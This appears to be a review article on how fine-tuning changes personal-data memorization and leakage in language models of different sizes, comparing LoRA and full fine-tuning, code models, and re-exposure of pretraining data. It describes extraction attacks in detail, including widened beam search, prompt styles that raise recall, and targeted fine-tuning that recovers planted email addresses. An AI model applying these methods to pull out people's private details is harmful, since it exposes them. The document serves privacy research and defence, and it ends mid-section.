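Longer passages are harder to guess, so they are a better test of memorization. Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*, added real medical records to fine-tuning data and checked whether models could reproduce the next 50 tokens exactly. When they trained each model on all the data in one place, even the lowest score after fine-tuning was more than ten times the score before it. In the Munich experiment, the scores before and after fine-tuning were similar, so any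 effect of memorization is much harder to see.

There is some evidence that the models did learn from the names. Szep and colleagues found that a model gave the tokens of the correct names a markedly higher probability after fine-tuning than before. But the model may just have become better at predicting names in German medical letters generally.

Fine-tuning may also have taught the models to write placeholders instead of names. The follow-up plans contained placeholders where names had been, and fine-tuning raised the number of placeholders in the output from 1,788 to 4,507. A placeholder does not count as a reproduced name, even if the model could have produced the name. If larger models learned to use placeholders more consistently, that could explain why their counts fell, but the researchers do not report the number of placeholders by model size.

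### More trainable parameters in the same model

Differences between models of different sizes can have causes other than size. Szep and colleagues also increased the number of trainable parameters in the smallest Llama model by raising the LoRA rank from 8 to 64.

| Rank | Trainable parameters | Correct answers, greedy | Different names, greedy | Correct answers, 32 samples | Different names, 32 samples |
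|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.6 million | 40 | 17 | 849 | 165 |
| 64 | 45.1 million | 40 | 23 | 849 | 199 |

With eight times as many trainable parameters, the model gave no more correct answers in the enhanced test, but its correct answers covered more different names. Similarly, larger fine-tuned Llama models got more different names right than smaller ones, but did not give more correct answers in total.

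The table may contain an error, so the result needs checking. Both totals are identical at the two ranks, which would be a remarkable coincidence. The greedy figures for rank 8 also match none of the five runs above, although the sampled figures match those of the first run. If the distinct counts are right, the increase is probably more than chance, because the 23 names at rank 64 are well above the 12 to 15 in the five runs at rank 8.

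Bossy and colleagues found that rank had a much stronger effect in Llama 3.2 3B. When medical records were repeated ten times in the fine-tuning data, the model reproduced none of the tested passages at rank 4, 0.3% at rank 16, 21% at rank 64 and 50% at rank 1,024. When records occurred only once, it reproduced less than 1% at every rank. More trainable parameters may therefore matter most for repeated text. But the two experiments also differ in what counts as a success, which is a single name in one and a 50-token passage in the other.

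### How often a name occurs

In pretraining, repetition has a strong effect on what a model reproduces. In the hospital letters, Szep and colleagues found only a weak link. They counted how often each name occurred in the training letters and how often the smallest Llama model output it in the enhanced test, using the cross-memorization count from the third run above. The line of best fit was

$$y = 0.047x + 1.124, \qquad R^2 = 0.237$$

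where *x* is the number of occurrences and *y* the number of times the model produced the name. The line predicts about 1.2 outputs for a name that occurs once and 5.8 for one that occurs 100 times. *R*² is the share of the variation in *y* that the line accounts for, so frequency leaves about three-quarters of it unexplained.

The researchers say that how often a detail appears in the data is a poor predictor of whether the model memorizes it. They suggest that the surrounding text and the detail's usefulness for the task matter more. Names in the letterheads were among the most frequent in the data but irrelevant to the follow-up plan, and the model memorized them only when the researchers raised the learning rate about tenfold.

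This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the analysis seems to leave out names that the model never produced. The chart's logarithmic axis starts at one output, and the line predicts more than one output for every name. In this run, the model produced 6,995 matches of 2,088 names, but the letters contain many thousands of other names. If the analysis had included those names with a count of zero, the line would have started much closer to zero.

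The result therefore describes how often the models output a name, given that they output it at least once. It provides little evidence about whether they are more likely to output frequent names at all, which is where repetition had a large effect in the Enron emails. An *R*² of 0.237 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.49, which is usually considered moderate. The cross-memorization count also includes names that the models copied from the prompt or guessed, which may hide a closer link between frequency and memory.

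### Dates, post codes and addresses

The letters also contain identifiers other than names, and the researchers counted these for the smallest Llama model. The number of different values is again in brackets. The count of names after fine-tuning comes from the unusual first run.

| Identifier | Ordinary, before | Ordinary, after | Enhanced, before | Enhanced, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 1 (1) | 1 (1) | 25 (15) | 91 (15) |
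| Dates | 1,339 (1,114) | 1,342 (1,076) | 1,460 (703) | 1,606 (724) |
| Post codes | 775 (19) | 30 (10) | 591 (10) | 0 (0) |
| Addresses | 33 (4) | 2 (2) | 37 (9) | 12 (4) |
| All identifiers, including others | 2,148 (1,138) | 1,378 (1,091) | 2,115 (739) | 1,709 (743) |

Fine-tuning nearly eliminated correct post codes and sharply reduced correct addresses. The base model's 775 correct post codes included only 19 different ones, which suggests it kept guessing a few common codes. According to Szep and colleagues, the counts fell because the fine-tuned model adopted the style of the task instead of filling in plausible details as the base model had. The drop therefore doesn't mean that the model forgot anything about the patients.

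Dates make up most of the remaining total. Many are probably easy to work out, because a letter that gives the admission date often also gives surgery and discharge dates that fall soon after it. A correct date is also usually less harmful than a correct name.

The effect on each kind of identifier also depends on the dataset. When the researchers fine-tuned the same model on about 28,000 synthetic financial documents, leakage rose for all kinds of identifier, but with about 2,000 real pathology reports it fell overall. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) reports a much higher rate than the Munich study. Models fine-tuned on clinical data to help diagnose disease reproduced more than 3,000 pieces of protected health information across 10,000 patient samples. In the ordinary test on the Munich letters, the smallest Llama model reproduced roughly one identifier for every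 15 to 20 letters. The models and prompts are too different to say why the rates vary.

Fine-tuning reduced the smallest Llama model's leakage of identifiers from the Munich letters by 36% in the ordinary test and 19% in the enhanced one. When only names are counted, leakage did not change in the ordinary test and rose in the enhanced one. The researchers give this breakdown only for that model, so it is unknown whether larger models also produce fewer post codes and addresses while the number of names they produce falls.

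## Does fine-tuning on personal data add more leakage in small models or in large ones?

Full fine-tuning usually adds more leakage in larger models than in smaller ones. The best evidence on personal identifiers comes from Qwen2.5 and GPT-2 models. Code models have shown the opposite pattern, but only for text they saw many times. With LoRA, the effect of size is unclear because some experiments found almost no memorization in most or all of the sizes they tested. Differences in the training method, the number of exposures and how studies count leakage each explain part of the disagreement. It may also matter whether the identifiers appear in the text the model learns to write or only in its input, but no experiment has compared the two across model sizes.

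### Invented patients and clients

Furukawa and Oprea built their fine-tuning data from real medical and legal questions on Reddit, each with one answer. They used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to extend each question and answer into a longer conversation in which the user asks for help with a task involving personal details, such as writing an email to a doctor, an insurance claim or a court filing.

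The personal details belong to invented people. Each has a name, date of birth, email address, phone number and home address, and appears only in conversations that fit their age, sex and background. On average, a person appears in 2.7 medical conversations or 2.5 legal ones. Most email addresses combine part of the person's name with extra letters and digits, so they are hard to guess.

The identifiers appear in the responses the model learns to write. Furukawa and Oprea used full fine-tuning and kept the model saved after the fifth pass through the data, when their main model, Qwen2.5-7B, had its lowest loss on held-out conversations.

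The tester always knows the target's name and can see the probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens. Furukawa and Oprea varied what else the tester knew, from nothing to the whole conversation with the identifiers removed. To compare model sizes, they gave the tester a summary of the target's symptoms in at most two sentences. An example prompt would be "Ada Quill is experiencing bloating and stomach cramps. The email of Ada Quill is".

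They also searched more thoroughly than most earlier studies. A standard beam search keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial answers at each step, in this case 100. Their method lets the pool grow to 500 before cutting it to 300, so it is more likely to keep an address whose first token is improbable. With only a name in the prompt and fifty answers allowed, this method recovered 15.9% of the medical dataset's email addresses from Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 10.1% for beam search and 4.0% for repeated sampling.

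The format of a prompt can affect leakage more than the facts it includes about the target. When the prompt gave only the name, fine-tuning raised the model's recall of home cities in the medical dataset by 4.7 percentage points. The gain was 7.9 points with the symptom summary, and 14.7 points when the prompt imitated the style of the training responses but mentioned a generic complaint, such as a headache, instead of the person's own. Comparing model sizes with only one kind of prompt may therefore miss part of what each model has learned.

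### The gain at three sizes

Furukawa and Oprea compared Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, using the same training settings. With five answers allowed, fine-tuning changed the recall of email addresses by −0.61 percentage points in the 3-billion model, +4.78 in the 7-billion model and +13.84 in the 14-billion model. Judging by the steps between the reported percentages, the test probably covered about a thousand people. If so, the smallest model recalled about six fewer correct addresses after fine-tuning, which is practically no change, and the largest recalled nearly 140 more.

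Dates of birth were much harder to recover. Even with fifty answers allowed, the largest model gained only 1.53 points and the other two gained very little.

This is the best available evidence that fine-tuning adds more leakage in larger models. The models belong to one family, the identifiers were new to all of them, and the calculation subtracts what each base model could already predict. The main weakness is that Furukawa and Oprea report only one trained model per size. The shared settings may also have suited some sizes better than others. For example, the 3-billion-parameter model might have memorized many more addresses with more passes or a higher learning rate.

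Furukawa and Oprea also fine-tuned Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash for five passes and tested it with only the target's name. With fifty answers allowed, fine-tuning raised its recall from 5.5% to 13.2% for email addresses and from 2.9% to 8.1% for cities. These gains of 7.7 and 5.2 points are close to those of Qwen2.5-7B in the same test. They show that commercial models can leak fine-tuning data too, but they are little help in judging the effect of size, because Google has not disclosed the model's parameter count. The test was also weaker, since Google's interface returns only the 20 most probable tokens at each step.

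### Earlier evidence from GPT-2

An older experiment on GPT-2 points in the same direction. Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, fine-tuned three sizes of the model on each of three datasets (judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, the Enron emails, and Yelp reviews of healthcare providers). They generated about four million tokens from each fine-tuned model without a prompt and calculated what share of the different identifiers in the fine-tuning data appeared in the output. They excluded every identifier that also appeared in 13 million tokens from a model without this fine-tuning, because the models could already produce those.

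| Dataset | 124 million parameters | 355 million | 774 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court judgments | 9.4% | 13.0% | 23.0% |
| Enron emails | 6.3% | 6.6% | 7.2% |
| Healthcare reviews | 11.3% | 11.2% | 13.6% |

The largest model recovered the most identifiers from every dataset, but the difference varied widely. When the parameter count rose sixfold, the share of identifiers recovered rose about 2.4-fold for the court judgments, but only about 15% for the Enron emails and 20% for the reviews. The experiment does not show why the increase varied, and the models are very small by current standards.

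In all three datasets, an identifier that occurred twice as often in the data appeared about twice as often in the output. Furukawa and Oprea found no such consistent pattern. They suggest this is because each of their identifiers occurred fewer than ten times and because they asked the model for one particular person's details.

### The code models that point the other way

In *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025) concluded that smaller models are more likely to reproduce their fine-tuning data. They trained StarCoder2 models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters on 20,000 files of Java code. They gave each model 100 tokens from a file and checked whether greedy decoding produced the next 50 exactly. After three passes through the training files, the share of exact matches had risen by 36.8 percentage points in the smallest model and 30.9 in the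 largest.

These figures cover only passages that occurred more than three times in the fine-tuning data. The researchers also tested rarer passages, with 1,000 samples in each group. The table gives the share of passages each model completed after fine-tuning, with the gain over its base model in brackets.

| Copies of the passage | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion | 15 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
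| 1 | 4.9% (+2.5) | 6.1% (+4.2) | 7.5% (+5.2) |
| 2 | 23.7% (+17.2) | 23.8% (+18.1) | 35.2% (+27.7) |
| 3 | 45.1% (+32.9) | 45.0% (+34.8) | 54.4% (+41.7) |
| More than 3 | 63.1% (+36.8) | 57.8% (+32.9) | 60.9% (+30.9) |

The largest model gained the most in the first three groups. The order reversed only for the most repeated passages, where the smallest and largest models ended up just 2.2 points apart. The result therefore doesn't support Salerno and colleagues' general advice to prefer larger models to reduce memorization.

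The researchers do not say whether they updated every parameter. They probably did, since they never mention LoRA and needed six 80-gigabyte GPUs and a memory-saving optimizer to train the largest model. The training also changed the models a great deal. After one pass, the share of passages from the original training data that the largest model could complete fell from 45.5% to 14.5%.

The experiment is about code, not personal identifiers. Much of the repeated text in code files is boilerplate, especially licences. In one labelled group of 917 passages, the smallest model could complete 120 before fine-tuning, and 107 of those were licences. The researchers noticed many names and email addresses in the models' output but did not count them separately, so the study can't show how model size affects their leakage.

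### Membership scores under full fine-tuning and LoRA

Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models*, compared fine-tuning methods on the same models. They trained each model for five passes over about 22,000 short passages from Wikipedia. They then used the same membership test as the Hubble experiment to measure how well each model's loss separated 2,000 of these passages from 2,000 unseen ones. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

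| Model | Full fine-tuning | Output layer only | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| GPT-2, 345 million | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| GPT-2, 762 million | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3, 1 billion | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.79 |

With full fine-tuning, the score rises steeply across the four GPT-2 models. With LoRA, it stays at chance level in all four and is clearly higher only in the 7-billion-parameter Llama model. The Llama score needs replication, because Hou and colleagues report a score of only 0.55 in another test that apparently used the same model, data and placement of the LoRA matrices.

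The scores show that larger GPT-2 models retained more after full fine-tuning. However, a high score does not mean that anyone could extract the text, and the scores can't be converted into a number of leaked addresses.

The scores may also partly reflect overfitting. Hou and colleagues trained every model for the same number of passes over the data, and a large model may begin to overfit sooner than a small one. Stopping each model before it began to overfit might have narrowed the gap.

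### Copied passages in GPT-2 and T5

Wang and Li also compared the methods across the GPT-2 family, but looked for copied text. They fine-tuned the models on scientific papers from 2023, after GPT-2's release, with ten copies of each sample. After ten passes, they generated 1,000 texts from each model without a prompt and ran plagiarism detection software on them. With full fine-tuning, larger models produced more exact copies and close paraphrases. With LoRA, the rate was close to zero at every size.

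They also used LoRA to train Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on conversations between patients and doctors, then used software to score how similar each generated text was to the closest training text. Fewer than five of the larger model's outputs passed the threshold for strong similarity.

These results don't rule out leakage of identifiers after LoRA training. A model that never copies a passage when it writes freely may still complete one when given its opening words. The software also searches for long matches, so it may miss short identifiers. *Exploring Memorization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2023) used the same detection method with a minimum match of 50 characters, which is longer than most email addresses.

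Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Google's T5 models, with 60 million to 3 billion parameters, on several tasks. They looked for copies of the input text, not of the answers the models learned to write, by giving each model the first 50 tokens of each of 10,000 inputs and comparing its output with the rest of that input.

The effect of size depended on the task. When models were fine-tuned to summarise news articles or answer patients' questions, the larger ones copied more. The base models' copying rate barely rose with size beyond 220 million parameters, so the increase in the larger models came mainly from fine-tuning. When models were fine-tuned to judge whether a film review was positive or to find answers in a text, the copying rate was low at every size.

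To check that the difference in memorisation between summarising and classifying did not come from the data, the researchers trained one model to summarise a set of customer reviews and another to classify the same reviews. The summarising model memorised more of them. The researchers suggest that a model must retain much of a review to summarise it, but may need only a few words to classify it.

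### How the experiments differ

The table compares these experiments with Szep and colleagues' experiment on hospital letters. Lukas and colleagues appear to have used full fine-tuning, as do Zeng and colleagues, although neither group calls it that.

| Study | Models | Method | What the test looked for | Passes | Effect of greater size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furukawa and Oprea | Qwen2.5, 3 to 14 billion | Full | Identifiers in trained responses | 5 | Larger gain |
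| Lukas and colleagues | GPT-2, 124 to 774 million | Apparently full | Identifiers in trained text | Until results on held-back data stopped improving | More identifiers, especially in court judgments |
| Salerno and colleagues | StarCoder2, 3 to 15 billion | Probably full | Passages of trained code | 3 | Larger gain for up to 3 copies, smaller gain for more |
| Hou and colleagues | GPT-2, 124 million to 1.5 billion | Full | Membership of trained passages | 5 | Higher score |
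| Hou and colleagues | Same models | LoRA | Same | 5 | None, score at chance level |
| Wang and Li | GPT-2, 124 million to 1.5 billion | Full | Copies of trained passages | 10 | More copying |
| Wang and Li | Same models | LoRA | Same | 10 | None, almost no copying |
| Zeng and colleagues | T5, 60 million to 3 billion | Apparently full | Copies of input text | Up to 10 | More copying in two tasks, none in two others |
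| Szep and colleagues | Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, 1 to 12 billion | QLoRA | Names that appeared only in inputs | Until results on held-back data stopped improving | Counts mostly rose in small models and fell in larger ones |

Two of the experiments, on hospital letters and on code, seem to show that fine-tuning adds more leakage in small models. A single explanation is unlikely to cover both, because they have little in common. The experiment on hospital letters used QLoRA and looked for names in the inputs, while the one on code probably used full fine-tuning and looked for repeated code that the models had learned to write.

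### Full fine-tuning or LoRA

The training method can change how model size affects memorization. Two studies, one by Hou and colleagues and one by Wang and Li, each compared full fine-tuning with LoRA on the same models and data. In both, memorization rose with model size under full fine-tuning and stayed flat under LoRA, at least up to 1.5 billion parameters.

The reason is less clear. Both teams used the same learning rate for the two methods, but practitioners usually give LoRA a higher one, so the LoRA models may have memorized less simply because they learned less. In Wang and Li's experiment, full fine-tuning also gave the best results on the writing task, although LoRA was not far behind.

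The number of trainable parameters does not seem to be the main obstacle to memorization with LoRA. Hou and colleagues suggest that LoRA can memorize only if it has enough of them, which would explain why only their 7-billion-parameter model had a high score. The parameter counts do not fit this explanation well. At their settings, LoRA trains about 4.9 million parameters in the largest GPT-2 model and 8.4 million in Llama 2 7B. Savine (2024), in *AI Safety*, trained only about half a million parameters in the same Llama model, on short medical texts, and found a membership score of 0.76, though his data and test were different from theirs.

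Memorization also depends on which of the model's matrices LoRA adapts. In a transformer, the design behind all these models, the query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens the model draws on, and the value matrix determines what information it takes from them. Hou and colleagues adapted the query and key matrices. Savine found that adapting the value matrix led to more memorization. With the smallest possible LoRA matrices, the score was 0.68 for the query or key matrix alone and 0.80 for the value matrix. Increasing the rank also raised the score, but only up to a rank of about 50.

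Low leakage in one LoRA setup does not show that LoRA is safe in general. Bossy and colleagues, for example, found extensive copying of repeated medical records at a very high rank.

The fine-tuning method could explain why fine-tuning had so little effect on the hospital counts compared with the Qwen2.5 results. But LoRA removed the size trend in the GPT-2 experiments without reversing it, so it doesn't explain why the larger models produced fewer names after fine-tuning. It also can't explain the code results if those models were fully fine-tuned.

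### Identifiers in the input or in the response

Furukawa and Oprea deliberately put the identifiers in the responses, which fine-tuning directly trains the model to produce. In the hospital experiment, the names appeared only in the input, and larger models may have learned more consistently to write placeholders instead of names.

This is a plausible explanation for the opposite results, but the two experiments also differ in training method, language, model family and type of identifier, any of which could be responsible.

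The T5 results provide some indirect evidence that models can memorize input text, and that larger models memorize more of it when the task depends on the details. When most of the details are irrelevant to the task, size makes little difference. The names in the hospital letters were irrelevant to the follow-up plans, so by this reasoning fine-tuning should have added little leakage at any size. The low counts in the hospital experiment fit this explanation, but it remains conjecture because Zeng and colleagues measured copied passages, not names.

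In a simple, direct test, researchers could fine-tune several sizes of one model family on the same records, with half of the identifiers in the responses and the other half only in the inputs.

### Number of passes and learning rate

The code experiment fits the prediction that larger models reproduce more text after a few exposures and smaller ones catch up later. The table shows the share of passages with more than three copies that each model could complete after each pass.

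| Passes | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion | 15 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.3% | 24.9% | 30.0% |
| 1 | 45.9% | 40.8% | 54.9% |
| 2 | 59.5% | 52.7% | 56.7% |
| 3 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 60.9% |

After one pass, the largest model was nine points ahead of the smallest. The largest then improved slowly, and the smallest had overtaken it by the second pass. For passages with fewer copies, the largest model was still ahead after three passes. Both patterns suggest the smallest model needed more exposures to reach the same level.

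The 7-billion-parameter model fits the catch-up explanation less well, because it was behind the smallest model throughout. Salerno and colleagues mention that StarCoder2's developers also found this model weaker than expected for its size. That explanation also doesn't predict that the small model would end up ahead, although the final difference of 2.2 points is small enough to be chance.

The number of exposures alone can't explain why the Qwen2.5 results look so different. Each invented patient appeared in 2.7 conversations on average, or about 13 exposures over five passes, while a passage of code with more than three copies had at least 12 over three passes. But a standard licence is much easier to learn than an email address with random characters, so the small code model may have been near the end of its learning when the small Qwen model had barely started. Testing the Qwen models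 after every pass would show whether the smallest one eventually catches up with the larger ones.

Learning rates also varied widely. Furukawa and Oprea used 0.000005, Salerno and colleagues 0.00003, Hou and colleagues 0.00005, and Wang and Li 0.0002. A rate's effect depends on the optimizer and the model, so these figures are not directly comparable. The hospital experiment showed that the learning rate can affect how much a model leaks, but none of the studies varied it across model sizes, so its effect on the size trend is unknown.

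### A higher starting point

A model that can already complete many passages has less room to improve. In the code experiment, fine-tuning raised the largest model's score by 5.9 points less than the smallest model's. The largest model's higher score before fine-tuning accounts for 3.7 points of this difference, and its lower score afterwards accounts for only 2.2.

One way to adjust for this is to divide the gain by the largest gain that was possible:

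$$\text{share of possible gain} = \frac{\text{after} - \text{before}}{100\% - \text{before}}$$

This is 50% (36.8 / 73.7) for the smallest model and 44% (30.9 / 70.0) for the largest. The adjustment reduces the gap between them but does not eliminate it.

With longer prompts, measuring each model's gain as a share of its possible gain reverses the order. Given 250 tokens of preceding code, the smallest model completed 81.5% of the passages after fine-tuning and the largest completed 88.8%. The smallest still gained more, 50.2 percentage points compared with 47.4, but only because it started lower. It achieved 73% of its possible gain, and the largest achieved 81%. The largest model leaked more by this measure and by final score.

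A high starting point therefore explains part of the code result. It does not explain the hospital results, where even the highest count of correct names was less than 0.1% of the names in the letters. Leakage could also have risen much further in the Qwen2.5 experiment, where the 7-billion-parameter model recovered only about 7% of the addresses after fine-tuning, with the symptom summary and five answers allowed.

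### Total and distinct counts

Much of the apparent conflict over the hospital letters comes from the way leaks are counted, because the fine-tuned Llama models rank differently depending on whether repeated identifiers are included. When each identifier is counted once, the larger models leaked more. This broadly agrees with Lukas and colleagues, who also counted each identifier once and found that the largest model recovered the most after fine-tuning.

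The two studies differ on what fine-tuning adds in larger models, even when each identifier is counted only once. Lukas and colleagues counted only identifiers that a model without the fine-tuning had not produced, and the largest model revealed the most of these. In the hospital experiment, the larger models produced fewer different names after fine-tuning than before.

Repeated text may also affect the code results. The researchers cut their samples from the files with a sliding window, so several samples could overlap or come from copies of the same licence. A model that memorized one licence could then score on many samples. The paper gives no count of different source texts, so it is unclear how much repetition contributed to the results.

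### Results from single training runs

Most of these studies appear to have trained each model only once. In the hospital experiment, one unusual run created an apparent trend, and the same could have happened in the other studies.

Results from three model sizes would be in increasing order by chance one time in six, so the order of the Qwen2.5 results is weak evidence by itself. The nine-point gap between the two larger models is more convincing, because it is far larger than the choice of about a thousand test subjects would normally produce. But without repeated training, no one can say how much the gain varies from run to run.

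The overall trend under full fine-tuning is less likely to be due to chance because separate studies agree on it. Membership scores rose with each increase in size across four GPT-2 models, which would happen by chance only one time in 24, and Wang and Li found a trend in the same direction with a different test and different data. For identifiers in modern models, though, the evidence still comes mainly from three Qwen2.5 models. Training each of them several times, with both full fine-tuning and LoRA, would show whether the 3-billion-parameter model really gains nothing and whether the largest model's advantage depends on the method.

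## Can later training expose personal data that a large model already holds?

Further training can make a model output personal details it learned earlier, even when the new training data contains none of them. In the largest experiment, models with up to 671 billion parameters produced more real Enron addresses after training on factual questions. The biggest model had the largest increase in one test but not in another, and the models differ in too many other ways to show that size was the cause.

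### Newly learned and re-exposed identifiers

Fine-tuning can increase leakage in two ways. The model can learn a new identifier from the fine-tuning data, as Qwen2.5 did with the invented patients' email addresses. Fine-tuning can also re-expose an identifier that the model had already learned but rarely output, making it easier to obtain.

Removing every name and phone number from the fine-tuning data prevents the model from learning new identifiers, but fine-tuning may still re-expose those it learned earlier. A test that uses only the fine-tuning data would miss these earlier identifiers, because the people affected may not appear in that data.

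Re-exposure could grow with model size because a model can only re-expose what it has stored. Suppose a small model has stored 50 addresses and outputs 10 of them when prompted, while a large model has stored 400 and outputs 100. If later training causes each model to output a quarter of its remaining stored addresses, the small model gains 10 and the large one gains 75. The gains could differ in this way even if both models learn the same number of new identifiers from the fine-tuning data. Relative to what each model output before, the small model's gain would still be larger, at 100% compared with 75%.

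There is some evidence that larger models store many facts that they can't readily recall. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the text that originally preceded it, and as recalled if the model could also answer differently worded questions about it. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. As model size increased, a larger share of the remaining errors came from facts that the models had stored but could not recall.

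Rare facts were especially hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited pages but could recall only 63.3% of those without reasoning first. Private contact details are usually rarer than anything on Wikipedia, so they may be even harder to recall. However, contact details also appear in fewer wordings, and Calderon and colleagues did not test them.

### Recovering details that researchers had planted

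Chen, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *The Janus Interface*, gave early evidence that further training can re-expose personal data in GPT-2. They fine-tuned the models on personal details and then on Wikipedia articles. The models then almost never produced the details when asked. After another round of fine-tuning on a small sample of the same kind of detail, they produced many of the others again. The table shows the share of details recovered before and after that last round.

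| Detail | 124 million parameters | 774 million | 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All email addresses in the Enron emails | 0.04% → 27.7% | 0.07% → 32.1% | 0.11% → 35.2% |
| Addresses outside the company | 0.03% → 1.4% | 0.31% → 2.3% | 0.19% → 3.7% |
| Places linked to people in court judgments | 0.23% → 5.4% | 0.46% → 5.8% | 0.22% → 6.2% |
| Social security numbers | 0.12% → 0.8% | 0.06% → 1.9% | 0.06% → 2.1% |

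The largest model recovered the most in every row. The models may have guessed much of the first row, because the last round could have taught them Enron's address format. The rates are far lower for addresses outside the company, but the largest model still recovered more than twice as many of these as the smallest.

Chen and colleagues also recovered 69.9% of the Enron addresses they sought from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and present this as further support for the size trend. This support is weak because OpenAI has not disclosed that model's parameter count or training data. The GPT-2 results are limited for a different reason, because those models had learned the details in recent fine-tuning and may have retained them better than details from pretraining.

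*Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter control. It applied the same added training, which contained no real personal records, to two matched models. Only one of them had previously trained on the target email addresses. Recovery of the addresses rose from 42% to 63% in that model and did not rise in the other. If the added training had only improved guessing, recovery should have risen in both.

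Recovery rose by 6 to 21 percentage points across six models with about 0.1 to 4 billion parameters. The effect was much weaker when the details had no regular connection to the names. A model may therefore need a familiar pattern to reproduce an address it has only partly memorized. If so, a phone number would be harder to re-expose than an email address built from its owner's name.

### Training on other people's addresses

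Borkar and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning could have a similar effect, even when nobody was trying to recover data. They saved their models after each tenth of training and checked which of the inserted Enron addresses each saved model reproduced. Each address occurred only once in the training data. Models failed to reproduce some addresses at the first check after training on them, but reproduced them at a later check. The researchers call this assisted memorization, and it made up as much as a third of the memorization they observed.

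The usual trigger was later text that contained the same names. Over five repeats of the experiment, 177 addresses surfaced late. When the researchers removed text that overlapped with the names in these addresses and repeated the relevant stretch of training, only 10 of the 177 surfaced.

Some of that drop could have come from changing the training text. In a separate test of four addresses, with seven repeats for each, the model output the address about 36% of the time after training on fresh text. At that rate, it should have output about 63 of the 177 again. Four addresses give only a rough baseline, but the gap between 63 and 10 suggests that the shared names mattered, and that training on one Ada's address can make a model more likely to output another Ada's.

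Retraining a model with more people's data can also increase the risk to people whose data was already included. Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL on ten nested sets of addresses, starting from the same base model each time. The model trained on all the addresses output up to about 7.5 times as many addresses from the smallest set as the model trained on that set alone. In 41 of the 45 comparisons between a smaller and a larger set, the model trained on the larger set output more of the addresses in the smaller one.

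Removing data also exposed other data. When the researchers deleted the addresses that a model had output and fine-tuned the base model again, the new model output different addresses in response to the same prompts. The original model had already given these addresses a relatively high probability.

Assisted memorization was less prominent in the smaller GPT-2 models. It also occurred in Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, but comparisons between model families are weak evidence about the effect of size. Borkar and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can expose personal data from pretraining. Their experiment supports this only indirectly, because all of these addresses first appeared in the fine-tuning data.

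### Fine-tuning on emails from pretraining

Nakka and colleagues tested two models that had seen the Enron emails in pretraining, then fine-tuned them on the same emails. In the email address test, they chose people who each had a different email domain, so that a model could not get the domain from someone else's address. The table shows the share of people for whom a model produced the correct detail at least once in 256 attempts.

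| Detail and prompt | GPT-J-6B, before → after | Pythia-6.9B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Email address, true prefix | 33.6% → 73.1% | 35.7% → 61.0% |
| Email address, name only | 14.0% → 58.1% | 10.1% → 46.4% |
| Phone number, true prefix | 11.7% → 62.3% | 12.4% → 35.5% |
| Phone number, name only | 0.5% → 11.2% | 0.7% → 11.7% |

Fine-tuning greatly increased leakage in every test, but the results do not show whether it exposed data the models already held or helped them learn more, because it trained them on the targets' emails again. Fine-tuning on half of the emails and testing only people who appear in the other half would help to distinguish these explanations. The two models are also nearly the same size, so comparing them provides no evidence of a size trend.

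### Reinforcement learning on factual questions

Zhang and Mireshghallah avoided this problem by using training data with no email addresses. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more probable. The 1,052 questions, many about obscure subjects, had short answers drawn from Wikipedia.

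The researchers say the questions contained no personal data, but one of their own examples asks for a named person's date of birth. The training therefore rewarded the models for retrieving at least one detail about a person from a name, which the test also required. Reinforcement learning on another subject, such as mathematics, might not have the same effect.

They tested each model on the same 200 hard-to-guess Enron addresses before and after this training, and also asked it to list any Enron addresses. The table gives recall at 10 for the named people's addresses and the number of real addresses each model produced when asked to list any.

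| Model | Named people, before → after | Absolute gain | After ÷ before | Free list, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.5% → 5.0% | 4.5 points | 10 | 0 → 16 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 5.0% → 13.5% | 8.5 points | 2.7 | 5 → 65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671B) | 15.5% → 37.0% | 21.5 points | 2.4 | 50 → 83 |

After fine-tuning, DeepSeek-V3.1 produced the addresses of 74 people, up from 31. The training questions contained no addresses, so the model must have either retained the additional ones from earlier training or guessed them.

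The controls provide evidence that the models were not just guessing addresses. No model produced the address of any invented employee, even after the training. In DeepSeek-V3.1's free lists, the number of real addresses rose by two-thirds, while the share of addresses that were real barely changed, from 82.0% to 82.2%. That share should have fallen if the model had mostly been inventing more addresses.

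Fewer refusals cannot explain most of the increase either. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 8.8% of requests for a named person's address before and after training. The refusal rate fell from 12.9% to 7.3% in Qwen3.5-397B and from 86.3% to 81.2% in Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B, the smallest model, therefore answered about 1.4 times as many requests as before, while its recall rose tenfold. A developer who checked only refusals would have seen little or no change.

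The size of the gains is less certain. Zhang and Mireshghallah trained each model once and reported the saved version with the highest recall, which probably exaggerates the improvement. They also had no matched model that had never seen the Enron emails. Such a control would show whether the training improved the models' guesses at real addresses.

### Does re-exposure grow with size?

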